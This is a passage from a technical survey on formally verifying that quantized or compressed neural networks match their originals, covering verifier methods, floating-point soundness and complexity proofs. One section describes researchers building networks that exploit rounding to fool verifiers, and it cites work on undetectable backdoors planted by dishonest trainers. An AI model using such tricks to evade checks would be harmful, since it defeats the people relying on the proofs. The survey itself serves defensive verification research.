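QEBVerif starts with differential verification. At a linear layer, it uses ReluDiff's update plus an error of up to half a rounding step in either direction (0.125 in the example). The activation step has more cases because a quantized neuron can also reach its upper limit. This gives it six possible states, compared with three for a ReLU neuron, so each pair has 18 combinations instead of nine.

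For the 49 inputs within three units of (9, 6), this method gives a lower bound of −0.245 and an upper bound of 0.118 on the difference. Running both networks on all 49 inputs shows that the difference actually ranges from −0.152 to 0.002. The bounds are therefore too loose to prove that the networks agree to within 0.2 on these inputs, although they do.

In such cases, QEBVerif falls back on mixed-integer programming and gives a solver the constraints of both networks. Rounding fits this format because, apart from ties, a whole number n is the rounded value of z when z − 0.5 ≤ n ≤ z + 0.5. QEBVerif also adds the difference bounds from the first stage as constraints to narrow the search. In principle, this second stage makes the method complete.

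The difference bounds exist in two versions. One uses plain intervals, and the other uses symbolic ones, as NeuroDiff does. The second is usually tighter, but it depends heavily on the number of bits. This table compares it with bounding each network separately, for one ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network and 25 questions about small input regions:

| Bits | Average width, separate bounds | Average width, symbolic difference | Proved, separate | Proved, symbolic |
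|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 145.7 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 2.58 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 3.57 | 0.01 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 3.67 | 0.01 | 0 | 25 |

With four bits, each rounding step is large, and the errors grow from layer to layer until the symbolic bounds are useless. The two networks are similar enough at eight or ten bits for difference tracking to work, but the advantage shrinks on larger regions. At about nine times the radius, even the ten-bit version yielded only five proofs.

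Zhang and colleagues tested the full method on about 2,700 questions involving collision-avoidance and digit networks, with an hour for each. The first stage, symbolic bounds, proved 60.19% of them on its own. Adding integer programming raised the share settled to 85.67%, and adding constraints from the first stage raised it to 88.59%. The largest network in this test had two hidden layers of 512 neurons. They ran only the first stage on a larger network, with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and it proved one of 150 questions at four bits and 27 at eight.

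Each question concerned only the score of the label that the original network gives to the central input. A small error in that score does not show that the label stays the same, since another label's score may have risen. The tool also computes its bounds in 32-bit floating point, so rounding could make them wrong even though the method is sound in theory.

### Letting counterexamples choose the number of bits

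Using more bits brings every weight at least as close to its original value, as long as none is clamped, but the output can still get worse. Suppose a neuron multiplies the same value by three weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1. Rounded to whole numbers, they become 1, 0 and 0, and the sum is still 1. With one more bit, they round to the nearest half and become 0.5, 0 and 0, which halves the sum. Similarly, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that a network that is robust at one bit width need not be robust at a larger one. An engineer therefore has to check each bit width separately.

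Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, automated this with a loop:

1. A genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidates) looks for the smallest number of bits per layer, between 2 and 52, such that the quantized network gives the right labels on a short list of inputs.
2. A verifier checks whether the candidate is top-1 equivalent to the original in a box around one sample from each class.
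3. If the check fails, the counterexample joins the list, and the search starts again. The new candidate must then give the right label on that input too.

A failed check rules out every choice of bit widths that makes the same mistake, but it doesn't directly show how many bits to add or where. The search then finds the remaining choice that uses the fewest resources.

In the evaluation, every run that finished did so in its first round, so the loop was never needed. A few sample inputs were apparently enough to find bit widths that the verifier accepted. For five collision-avoidance networks, these widths were between 5 and 14 bits per layer. Two digit-recognition networks with at most 35 ReLU neurons needed 3 or 4 bits per layer, but the verifier proved this only when at most 10 pixels could vary. It ran out of time when all 784 could vary.

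Such local proofs cover little, so a verified network can still lose accuracy. On a flower-classification task, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3% after a quantization that the verifier had approved. A quantization method without proofs, which Matos and colleagues had adapted for the comparison, reached only 23.3% on the same task. But on one digit network with an original accuracy of 92.0%, the method without proofs kept 91.3%, while the verified version dropped to 86.7%. Both verified networks agree with their originals throughout the chosen boxes, but most of the test inputs presumably lie outside them.

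CEG4N quantizes only the weights and keeps inference in floating point, so Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues were able to use NNEquiv as an alternative verifier in *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*. In *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead compare real-valued networks with quantized versions that compute in integers, and divide the work among parallel processes.

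Some applications can tolerate disagreements if the system detects them. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) uses verification to compute an upper limit on the confidence of inputs that the two networks classify differently, so the networks agree on any input above this limit. Its correction system uses the limit to detect and eliminate inconsistent labels at run time. Unlike a proof of delta-top-1 equivalence, this approach computes the confidence threshold instead of requiring one in advance.

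### The same sum in a different order

CEG4N runs each network in two forms, a Python program for the search and a C program for the verifier. Matos and colleagues call the two forms equivalent because they share the same parameters, but shared parameters don't guarantee equivalence on real hardware. Sena, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* that floating-point numbers are quantized too.

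A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. Just above 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and the order of a three-number sum matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

With 64-bit numbers, both lines give 1. A neuron with 784 inputs adds 784 products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. Parallel hardware may add the products in whatever order they arrive, so the same machine can return different results for the same input.

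*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Doing the verifier's calculations with exact fractions, as NNEquiv does for some of its checks, helps with theoretical soundness but not practical soundness.

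### Verified networks that failed when run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found concrete cases where verification failed. They used image classifiers trained to be robust and MIPVerify, a complete verifier for single networks. They tested five standard implementations of the same type of layer, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. For each implementation, they found pairs of images that received different labels even though MIPVerify had ruled out any such pair. The implementations had different rounding errors, so each needed its own images.

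In these cases the verifier's claim was only just true, because somewhere in the verified region the correct label's score was so slightly above another label's that rounding could reverse their order. Jia and Rinard also changed one input value by up to a millionth. No neuron changed its state, so the output should have followed a straight line, but it fluctuated irregularly. MIPVerify's solver also uses floating point, so some of the error may have come from the verifier. Either way, requiring a slightly larger margin would have excluded these cases.

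Szász and colleagues showed that a small safety margin is not always enough. They modified a digit classifier by adding neurons that respond to rounding differences like those in the three-number sum and can change the network's labels. With the same weights, one such network was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it handled one. Another network's accuracy changed in the same way between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

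Szász and colleagues then ran ten set-ups of eight well-known verifiers on the modified networks. All ten detected the problem in the easiest network, and four detected it in a harder one. All ten missed it in two others. One of these two failed when the precision changed. The other could fail in principle, but it behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried.

These networks were built to deceive verifiers, so they provide little evidence of how often an honestly trained network fails. They matter most to a buyer who relies on a proof about a network from an untrusted supplier. Both studies concern single networks, but equivalence tools have the same weakness because they use the same interval, zonotope and integer-programming methods.

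### Why exact equivalence needs a tolerance

If the same weights produce different last digits on two machines, the network on one machine is not exactly equivalent to the network on the other. Regrouping a sum can also change the last digits, so a network rewritten in this way may not be exactly equivalent to the original. When hardware varies the order of addition, the same input can produce different outputs, so Szász and colleagues define f(x) as the set of all outputs that can occur.

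A proof that two ideal networks agree within a tolerance extends to the deployed networks, with a larger tolerance, if the rounding error can be bounded. Suppose that each deployed network stays within ρ of its ideal version in every score. If a verifier has proved that the ideal networks' scores differ by less than ε, the deployed networks' scores differ by less than ε + 2ρ. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.001, this bound is 0.052.

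Rounding can also change labels. Where a network's top two scores differ by less than 2ρ, it may give different labels on different machines, so no proof in real arithmetic can guarantee top-1 equivalence there. The two deployed networks are certain to agree only where one network's top score leads its second by at least 2(ε + 2ρ).

### Outward rounding, fixed orders and exact bits

Verifiers usually make their own arithmetic safe with outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up when they cannot be represented exactly. The resulting interval always contains the true real-number value, but it can miss the result of a machine that adds in a different order. For example, a verifier that computes (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 needs no rounding and obtains [1, 1]. A machine that adds 1 to 16,777,216 before subtracting 16,777,216 returns 0. If the verifier used that order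 too, it would obtain [0, 2], which contains both results.

To be safe for every order, interval arithmetic would have to use the order that produces the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. A cruder method avoids the search. By a textbook estimate, the error in adding n products of weights and inputs, in any order, is at most about

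n × 2⁻²⁴ × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

if no step uses less than 32-bit precision. For a neuron with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and weights of at most 0.05, this is about 0.002. For the three-number sum it is about 6, so the estimate would also expose neurons that rely on huge numbers cancelling out. The cost is looser bounds, because the verifier must add such an error at every neuron and carry it through all later layers. The estimate also applies only to plain sums of products. One of the implementations that Jia and Rinard tested uses a faster method for convolutions, with larger errors, and they leave open how well rounding bounds would work for it.

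Another remedy is to fix the order of addition in the deployed software by using deterministic kernels. The network then has one output per input, and interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. However, the software can no longer add numbers in whatever order is fastest. The proof also holds only for the environment the verifier modelled, so a new processor, library or batch size may require a new proof. To compare two networks, the verifier needs these details for both. Even then, exact equivalence can fail if the original and the replacement add in different orders.

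The most precise remedy is to model each operation bit by bit. SMT solvers can do this for floating point in principle, but Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that the solvers used for neural networks all relied on inexact arithmetic for speed. Bit-exact models are more practical for networks that compute entirely in integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a sum exceeds the available range, so a fully quantized network can produce identical outputs on every machine, which is why Jia and Rinard recommend such networks. Overflow remains a risk, and *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) discusses it as a form of attack on networks that process encrypted data.

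Exact integer models are also hard to verify. Sena and colleagues describe verifying quantized networks as PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that this is harder than NP. Checking a counterexample still takes only one run of each network, so the extra difficulty presumably arises because bit-level formulas can express more than a plain comparison of two small networks. The choice of encoding also matters in practice. Matos and colleagues report that an integer-programming encoding of quantized networks clearly outperformed the earlier bit-level formulas.

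Quantization makes the replacement's arithmetic exact, but the original usually still runs in floating point, which QEBVerif models with real numbers. An engineer who wants a guarantee about both deployed programs must therefore add the original's rounding error to the tolerance, or compare the quantized network with a version of the original whose arithmetic is fixed.

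## Why the problem is hard in the worst case

Fixing the arithmetic removes doubts about rounding, but it doesn't make equivalence easier to prove. Every complete method described so far can run out of time on some pairs of networks, and tighter bounds or faster processors only change which pairs. This is probably unavoidable, because deciding whether a violation of equivalence exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

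### Checking a claimed disagreement

The natural way to show that two networks disagree is to give an input on which their outputs differ. But an input is a list of real numbers, which can have any number of digits, so it isn't obvious that there is always a counterexample short enough to write down.

A list of neuron states, with one bit per neuron to record whether it is active, avoids this difficulty. The states define a polytope of inputs on which both networks are linear. To check the claim, one uses linear programs to maximise the gap between the outputs over the part of this polytope inside the input region. If the maximum reaches ε, the networks are not epsilon-equivalent. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, and an input that attains the maximum needs only polynomially many digits.

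For the maximum network and its look-alike on the box from 0 to 10, the list that leads to the largest difference, 0.853, has six bits, which mark h₁, h₂, k₁ and k₃ as active and h₃ and k₂ as inactive. Top-1 equivalence requires solving a linear program for each pair of labels, which is still fast.

The hard part is choosing the right list out of all the possible ones.

### A network that evaluates a logical formula

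To show that the search is hard in general, one translates a problem already known to be hard into a question about networks. The usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses such as

(A or B or not C)

In 3-SAT, each clause joins three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true, and it is NP-complete.

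Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a translation that is simple enough to check by hand. The network has one input per variable, between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The value ℓ of a literal is x if the literal is the variable itself and 1 − x if it is the negation. Each clause gets four neurons:

- three literal neurons, ReLU(ℓ₁ − 1/2), ReLU(ℓ₂ − 1/2) and ReLU(ℓ₃ − 1/2), each with output weight 2/3
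- one overflow neuron, ReLU((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − 1/3), with output weight −1

Take the clause above with A, B and C all true. The literal values are 1, 1 and 0. The first two literal neurons output 1/2 each, which contributes 2/3 after weighting. The average literal value is 2/3, so the overflow neuron outputs 1/3, and the clause contributes 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The other cases work the same way:

| True literals | Literal neurons, weighted | Overflow neuron, weighted | Clause contributes |
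|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

A true clause therefore contributes 1/3 no matter how many of its literals are true, and a false clause contributes 0. If an assignment makes u of the m clauses false, the network's output g at the corresponding corner of the cube is (m − u)/3.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and a fractional input might conceivably score higher than any corner. Soltanalian proves that it cannot, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. His proof adds up terms over the whole formula, but the argument also works one clause at a time. Let δ be the distance from a literal's value ℓ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Then

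(2/3) ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) = (ℓ − δ)/3

If ℓ is at least 1/2, then δ = 1 − ℓ and both sides equal (2ℓ − 1)/3. If ℓ is smaller, then δ = ℓ and both sides are 0. Write L for the average of the three literal values and D for the sum of their three distances. The clause contributes

L − D/3 − ReLU(L − 1/3) = min(L, 1/3) − D/3

If the clause is true after rounding, it contributes at most 1/3. If it is false after rounding, each literal's value equals its distance, so L = D/3 and the clause contributes at most 0. So g is never higher at an input than at the corner the input rounds to, and the maximum of g over the whole cube is (m − u)/3, where u is now the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

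One more neuron turns this into an equivalence question:

f(x) = ReLU(g(x) − (m/3 − 1/6))

If some assignment satisfies the formula, g reaches m/3 and f reaches 1/6. If none does, g never exceeds (m − 1)/3, the input of the last neuron never exceeds −1/6, and f is 0 everywhere on the cube. So f is exactly equivalent to the zero network, which outputs 0 for every input, if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. The network has 4m + 1 neurons, and its description is at most a constant factor longer than the formula. A program that decided exact equivalence in polynomial time could therefore be used to decide 3-SAT in polynomial time.

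With small changes, the same network covers the other definitions. For epsilon-equivalence, multiplying the output by 6ε makes it either reach ε or stay at 0. For top-1 equivalence, both networks get a second score that is always 1/12. The zero network then always gives label 2, and the other network gives label 1 on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The problem is still hard if the networks only have to agree where the reference network is confident. The construction works for delta-top-1 equivalence with δ = 0.9 if the second score is 3 in both networks and f is multiplied by 36. The reference is the zero network, which then outputs label 2 with 95% confidence on every input. If the formula is satisfiable, the other network's first score reaches 6 on some input, so it outputs label 1 there.

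### What random testing would face

The same construction shows how small a disagreement can be. Suppose a Boolean formula has n variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. Soltanalian does not calculate the size of the region of the cube where f then differs from the zero network, but a bound follows from the formula for one clause.

f is positive only where g exceeds m/3 − 1/6. If an input rounds to an assignment that makes even one clause false, g is at most (m − 1)/3, which is too low. The input must therefore round to the satisfying assignment. There, each clause contributes at most 1/3 − D/3, so the values of D for all clauses must add up to less than 1/2. If variable i occurs dᵢ times in the formula, and its input is δᵢ away from its value in the satisfying assignment, this condition is

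d₁δ₁ + d₂δ₂ + … + dₙδₙ < 1/2

Every variable occurs at least once, since otherwise changing it would give a second satisfying assignment. The distances δ₁ to δₙ must therefore add up to less than 1/2. With two variables, the points that meet this condition form a right triangle with two sides of length 1/2 and an area of (1/2)²/2. With three, they form a corner of the cube with a volume of (1/2)³/6. In n dimensions, the volume is

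(1/2)ⁿ / n!

For 20 variables, this is 2⁻²⁰/20!, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. Testing a billion random inputs per second would take at least 80 million years on average to find one disagreement. The true volume is usually much smaller, because variables occur more than once. If the formula has 80 clauses and each variable occurs 12 times, the sides shrink from 1/2 to 1/24, and the bound falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶. The network for such a formula has 321 neurons, about as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks.

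However, this pair is easy to tell apart by other means. The cube has only about a million corners, and the satisfying assignment is one of them, so a tester who tried the corners would find it almost at once. The calculation shows that uniform random sampling can miss a disagreement practically forever, even in a network of modest size. The difficulty for every method comes from the number of corners, which doubles with each variable and reaches about 10^30 with 100 variables.

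### The theorems for each kind of equivalence

Researchers first proved that verifying a single network is hard. As Teuber and colleagues (2021) recount, Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on the input and output. Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021 that the problem remains hard even for highly restricted shallow networks.

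Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, strengthened this further by proving that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for every input region that contains an open set, however small. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer, not the shape of the region.

Restricting the inputs to a small region does not make the problem easier in the worst case. In the 3-SAT network, replacing each input xᵢ by (xᵢ − cᵢ)/r shrinks the unit cube to a box with sides of length r. The first-layer weights grow by a factor of 1/r, and the problem is as hard as before. The small balls around digit images in the earlier experiments are often easier in practice because they leave few neurons unstable, but this is not guaranteed for every network.

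For epsilon-equivalence, the 2021 proof by Teuber and colleagues uses a pair of networks that share almost everything. It starts from a single-network question about some network N and a list of constraints. The reference is N itself. The replacement computes N(x) and adds a term d* to its outputs. To obtain d*, extra neurons calculate v, the largest amount by which any constraint fails (v is 0 or negative if all of them hold), and then

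d* = max(0, 2ε − max(0, v + ε))

If every constraint holds, d* is at least ε, and the networks violate epsilon-equivalence. If any constraint fails, v is positive and d* is below ε. ReLUs alone can compute the largest of several values, since the larger of a and b is a + ReLU(b − a). Any tool that decides epsilon-equivalence can therefore answer the original question about N.

The two networks resemble an original and a slightly modified copy. Differential verification exploits this similarity and can cancel the computation they share, but it must still compute how large d* can become, which is the hard part.

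Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, make the related point that knowing the reference completely does not make the comparison easy. The reference can be any fixed, easily built network with at least two hidden layers. Adding a hard network such as f to it gives a replacement that is exactly equivalent to the reference only if the added network is 0 everywhere.

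Teuber and colleagues proved in 2024 that finding a violation of top-1 equivalence is also NP-complete. A violation requires some label to score strictly higher than the one it should not beat, whereas the standard single-network question also accepts equality. They therefore first proved that the single-network question remains NP-complete when it contains only strict inequalities, and then reduced this strict version to top-1 equivalence.

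For delta-top-1 equivalence, finding a violation is known to be at least as hard as any problem in NP, but nobody has shown that the problem belongs to NP. Once the neuron states are fixed, the scores are linear functions of the input, but the condition that softmax confidence reaches δ involves a sum of exponentials. With three or more labels, this condition defines a curved region, so a linear program can no longer decide whether the region contains a disagreement. VeryDiff's linear margin only approximates that region, so it doesn't solve this problem.

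### True equivalences without short proofs

Certificates for "no counterexample exists" can be very large, as with Marabou's proof trees. A better format might shorten many of them, but probably not all. If every true equivalence had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, equivalence would be in NP. Since equivalence is coNP-complete, every problem in coNP would then be in NP too, and the two classes would be the same, which is probably false.

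Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because it implies P ≠ NP but isn't known to follow from it. If NP and coNP do differ, then for every proof format and every polynomial limit on proof length, some equivalent pair of networks has no proof within the limit.

A single satisfying assignment, which takes one bit for each of the n variables, is enough to prove that the 3-SAT network f differs from the zero network. Proving that the two networks are equal requires showing that all 2ⁿ assignments fail. One argument can rule out many assignments at once, and some formulas have very short proofs, but no known method gives short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula.

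This limit applies to proofs as well as to the programs that search for them. Even a supplier with unlimited computing power who knows that a compressed network matches the original may be unable to give a buyer a proof the buyer can check in reasonable time. Many pairs of equivalent networks do have short proofs. For example, comparing the weights is enough to show that two identical copies of a network are equivalent.

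### Few inputs and few layers

The 3-SAT network needs one input for every variable, so its difficult cases have many inputs. Many control networks have only a few, which makes the problem easier. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has a crease that divides the input space in two. With two inputs the creases are lines, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than the 2^100 combinations of active and inactive neurons. With d inputs, n neurons produce at most about n^d pieces. Each further hidden layer can cut every existing piece in the same way, so a network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces.

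Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists these pieces one layer at a time, keeps only those with a full-dimensional interior, and solves linear programs on each. The algorithm also works if linear constraints bound the input region. Running two networks side by side adds their widths, so equivalence checking takes polynomial time when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed.

The exponent can still make the bound enormous. Two collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each have a combined width of 100 neurons per layer, which gives a bound of 100^30, or 10^60 pieces. That is far fewer than the 10^180 possible activation patterns, but too many for any computer to list. With 784 pixels as inputs, the bound is larger than the number of patterns and therefore useless.

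The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows exponentially in n, so that even an algorithm taking about 2^√n steps is impossible. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Froese and colleagues show that under this hypothesis, for any fixed number of layers from two upwards, the running time must grow as the network's size raised to a power proportional to d, the number of inputs. This rules out an algorithm whose running time grows as, say, 2^d times the cube of the network's size, in which d affects only the constant factor and not the power. They therefore call enumeration "essentially optimal".

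Their proof needs difficult problems that fit into few inputs, which the 3-SAT network cannot provide. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask whether it contains one node of each colour such that every two of them are joined by an edge. The network has one input per colour. Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The greedy choice begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 13. For a node with number w, three neurons compute

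ReLU(8(x − w) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − w)) + ReLU(8(x − w) − 1)

This is a spike that equals 1 at x = w and 0 when x is at least 1/8 away from w. For each edge, another three neurons compute a similar spike that peaks when the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the two nodes' numbers. If the inputs match one node of each colour, the total is 1 for each colour plus 1 for each connected pair. With three colours, the total reaches 6 if the graph contains three nodes of different colours that are all connected to each other, and otherwise stays at 5 or less.

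Subtracting 5 and applying one more ReLU gives a network that outputs 0 everywhere exactly when no three nodes fit, so the question is again whether a network equals the zero network. The number of inputs equals the number of colours, so the lower bound for the graph problem carries over to exact equivalence with the zero network, for networks with at least two hidden layers. The lower bound also holds when the inputs are restricted to a bounded region. The nodes' numbers grow no faster than the cube of the number of nodes, so a box of roughly that size contains every input that could solve the problem. Dividing the inputs by the box's side length rescales the box to the unit cube.

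Exact equivalence is much easier to check when the networks have only one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues note that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such a network is 0 everywhere. This also settles equivalence, because the difference between two networks with one hidden layer is itself such a network. Each crease runs straight across the whole input space, so only neurons with the same crease can cancel each other's bend. It is therefore enough to group the neurons by crease, check that every group cancels, and check that the remaining linear function is 0. On a box, the same method works if one ignores creases that miss the box's interior.

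Allowing a tolerance makes the one-layer case hard again. In the 3-SAT network without its last neuron, g lies between −m/6 and m/3, and it reaches m/3 only if the formula is satisfiable. So g stays within a tolerance of m/3 from the zero network exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The second score can likewise be m/3 − 1/6 for a top-1 question, which also removes the need for a second hidden layer:

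| Question | One hidden layer | Two or more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Are the networks exactly equivalent? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Are they epsilon-equivalent? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Are they top-1 equivalent? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Zonotopes show this difference geometrically. Take a network with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights of 1. Each neuron ReLU(w·x) corresponds to the line segment from 0 to w, and the sum of these segments is a zonotope. Two such networks are equal everywhere if their zonotopes are equal, which one can check by comparing segments. One network's output is never larger than the other's if its zonotope lies inside the other's. Deciding whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete.

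Froese and colleagues prove that comparing a network with the zero network is hard even with a single input, if the network can be deep. In their proof, the input encodes a list of whole numbers as digits, as 352 encodes 3, 5 and 2. Each of the first layers extracts one digit, and the later layers use the digits as if they were separate inputs. Extra layers can therefore replace extra inputs, so only a limit on both the number of inputs and the depth guarantees polynomial time.

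These lower bounds constrain how the exponent grows but leave its exact size open. An algorithm with a tenth of the exponent would not contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis but would reduce 10^60 to 10^6 in the example above. So a large practical improvement over enumeration remains possible for networks with five inputs.

### Does random noise make the hard cases disappear?

The hard networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights that no training run would produce, so one could object that they are artificial. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, similarly can take exponentially many steps on specially designed inputs but is usually fast. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 with smoothed analysis, which averages the running time over small random changes to every number in an input chosen by an adversary. Under this measure, the simplex method takes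 polynomial time.

Soltanalian asks whether the same holds for verification. An adversary chooses a ReLU network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise, with values clipped to [−2, 2] and rounded to a fixed number of bits. The verifier must decide whether the noisy network's output g stays at or below a threshold τ on the unit cube. This is also a top-1 equivalence question, because one can compare a network with scores (g, τ) to one with scores (0, τ).

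He concludes that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every base network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers consider such algorithms as unlikely as P = NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005).

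The construction of f above would fail under such noise if the formula were large, because satisfiability can change the maximum of g by as little as 1/3, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses. Soltanalian therefore uses a stronger theorem, proved by Håstad in 2001, which states that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. The maximum of g is then either m/3 or at most 0.3m, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, about 0.017m, on each side.

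To compare the noise with this margin, Soltanalian limits how strongly each weight and bias can affect the output anywhere on the cube. These limits add up to at most 23m. At the stated noise level, the bound on the output's change averages about 0.009m, roughly half the margin. Because the noise terms are independent, large deviations from this average are rare, and the probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). For the smallest formulas he considers, with 64 clauses, this bound is about 0.03%. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for the original problem, which would build the network, add the noise and run the verifier.

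His numerical experiments, which combine copies of a small 32-neuron network, fit this explanation. When every copy contributed to the margin, the noise level at which his bound preserved the answer half the time barely changed between one copy and 128. When only one copy contributed, that level fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085. Direct optimisation suggests that when every copy contributes, the answer often survives much stronger noise than the theorem allows. At a standard deviation of 0.042, the success rate rose from 69.5% for one copy to 99.1% for 128. At 0.063, however, the noise systematically shifted the maximum in one direction, and adding copies no longer pushed the success rate towards 100%.

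Soltanalian, the report's only author, acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore and audit the proof, design the experiments and draft the text, so some parts of the report deserve more trust than others. The formula for the maximum of g is easy to prove independently, as shown above, and Soltanalian also checked it against an integer-programming solver on 18 random formulas. The noise theorem depends on a longer chain of estimates that other researchers should check. Its conclusion is plausible because he outlines a second route to a similar result, using a network that adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph, with two ReLUs per edge. The network's maximum on the unit cube is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the graph's nodes are split in two, which is also hard to approximate.

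Even if the theorem is correct, it answers only part of the objection. It shows that the hard cases do not depend on perfectly tuned weights, because the problem is hard on average across a neighbourhood of each base network. But the adversary still chooses the base network, and training might never produce a network near it. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict running times for trained networks. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms when few neurons are unstable, the number of inputs is fixed, or training produces large margins.

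VeryDiff settled nearly all the equivalence questions about trained, pruned collision-avoidance networks but left many about a trained digit network open. The hardness theorems don't account for either result. When a tool times out on a trained network, the question may be inherently hard, or the tool's bounds may just be too loose.

Worst cases matter more when someone has a reason to create them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can produce a network that differs from an honestly trained one in a way no efficient test can detect.

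## Whether Rice's theorem applies to a finite network

Rice's theorem does not apply to feed-forward networks, because it covers only kinds of program that can compute everything computable. The theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of ordinary computer programs, whether the two are equivalent. If it covered feed-forward networks too, no verifier for them could be both sound and complete, however much time it had. A coNP-complete problem does have an algorithm, although the algorithm may run longer than anyone can wait.

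### Rice's theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite program and an unlimited tape for memory. Each machine computes a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. This function may be partial, because on some inputs the machine may run forever and never answer. Suppose we number all the machines and write φₑ for the function that machine e computes. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, define a property of machines as a set P of these numbers and consider two conditions:

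- P is nontrivial if at least one machine has the property and at least one lacks it.
- P is extensional if it depends only on the function computed: whenever φₘ = φₙ, either both m and n are in P or neither is.

Rice's theorem states that every nontrivial extensional property is undecidable, which means that no algorithm, given a machine's number, can always determine correctly whether that machine has the property.

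For any fixed machine r, "computes the same function as r" meets both conditions, so equivalence to r is undecidable even if r always outputs 0. Hemaspaandra and Rothe's *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives an example of a property that the theorem does not cover, which is whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. This property is not extensional, because two machines can compute the same function at different speeds. It is also easy to decide by running the machine for seven steps.

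The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a machine M ever stops on an input x. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. If one did, we could build a machine that takes a machine's number e, runs forever if machine e halts on the input e, and halts otherwise. Given its own number, this machine would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

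Now suppose that an algorithm decides some nontrivial extensional property P. It could then solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Let u be a machine that never halts on any input, and assume that u lacks P. (If u has P, use the opposite property instead, since an algorithm for one also decides the other.)
2. Choose a machine q that has P. One exists because P is nontrivial.
3. Given M and x, write a new machine T. On any input n, T first runs M on x, ignores the result, and then runs q on n.
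4. Ask the algorithm whether T has P.

If M halts on x, T computes the same function as q and so has P. If M runs forever, T never returns an output, just like u, and so lacks P. The algorithm could therefore be used to decide whether M halts on x, which no algorithm can do in general.

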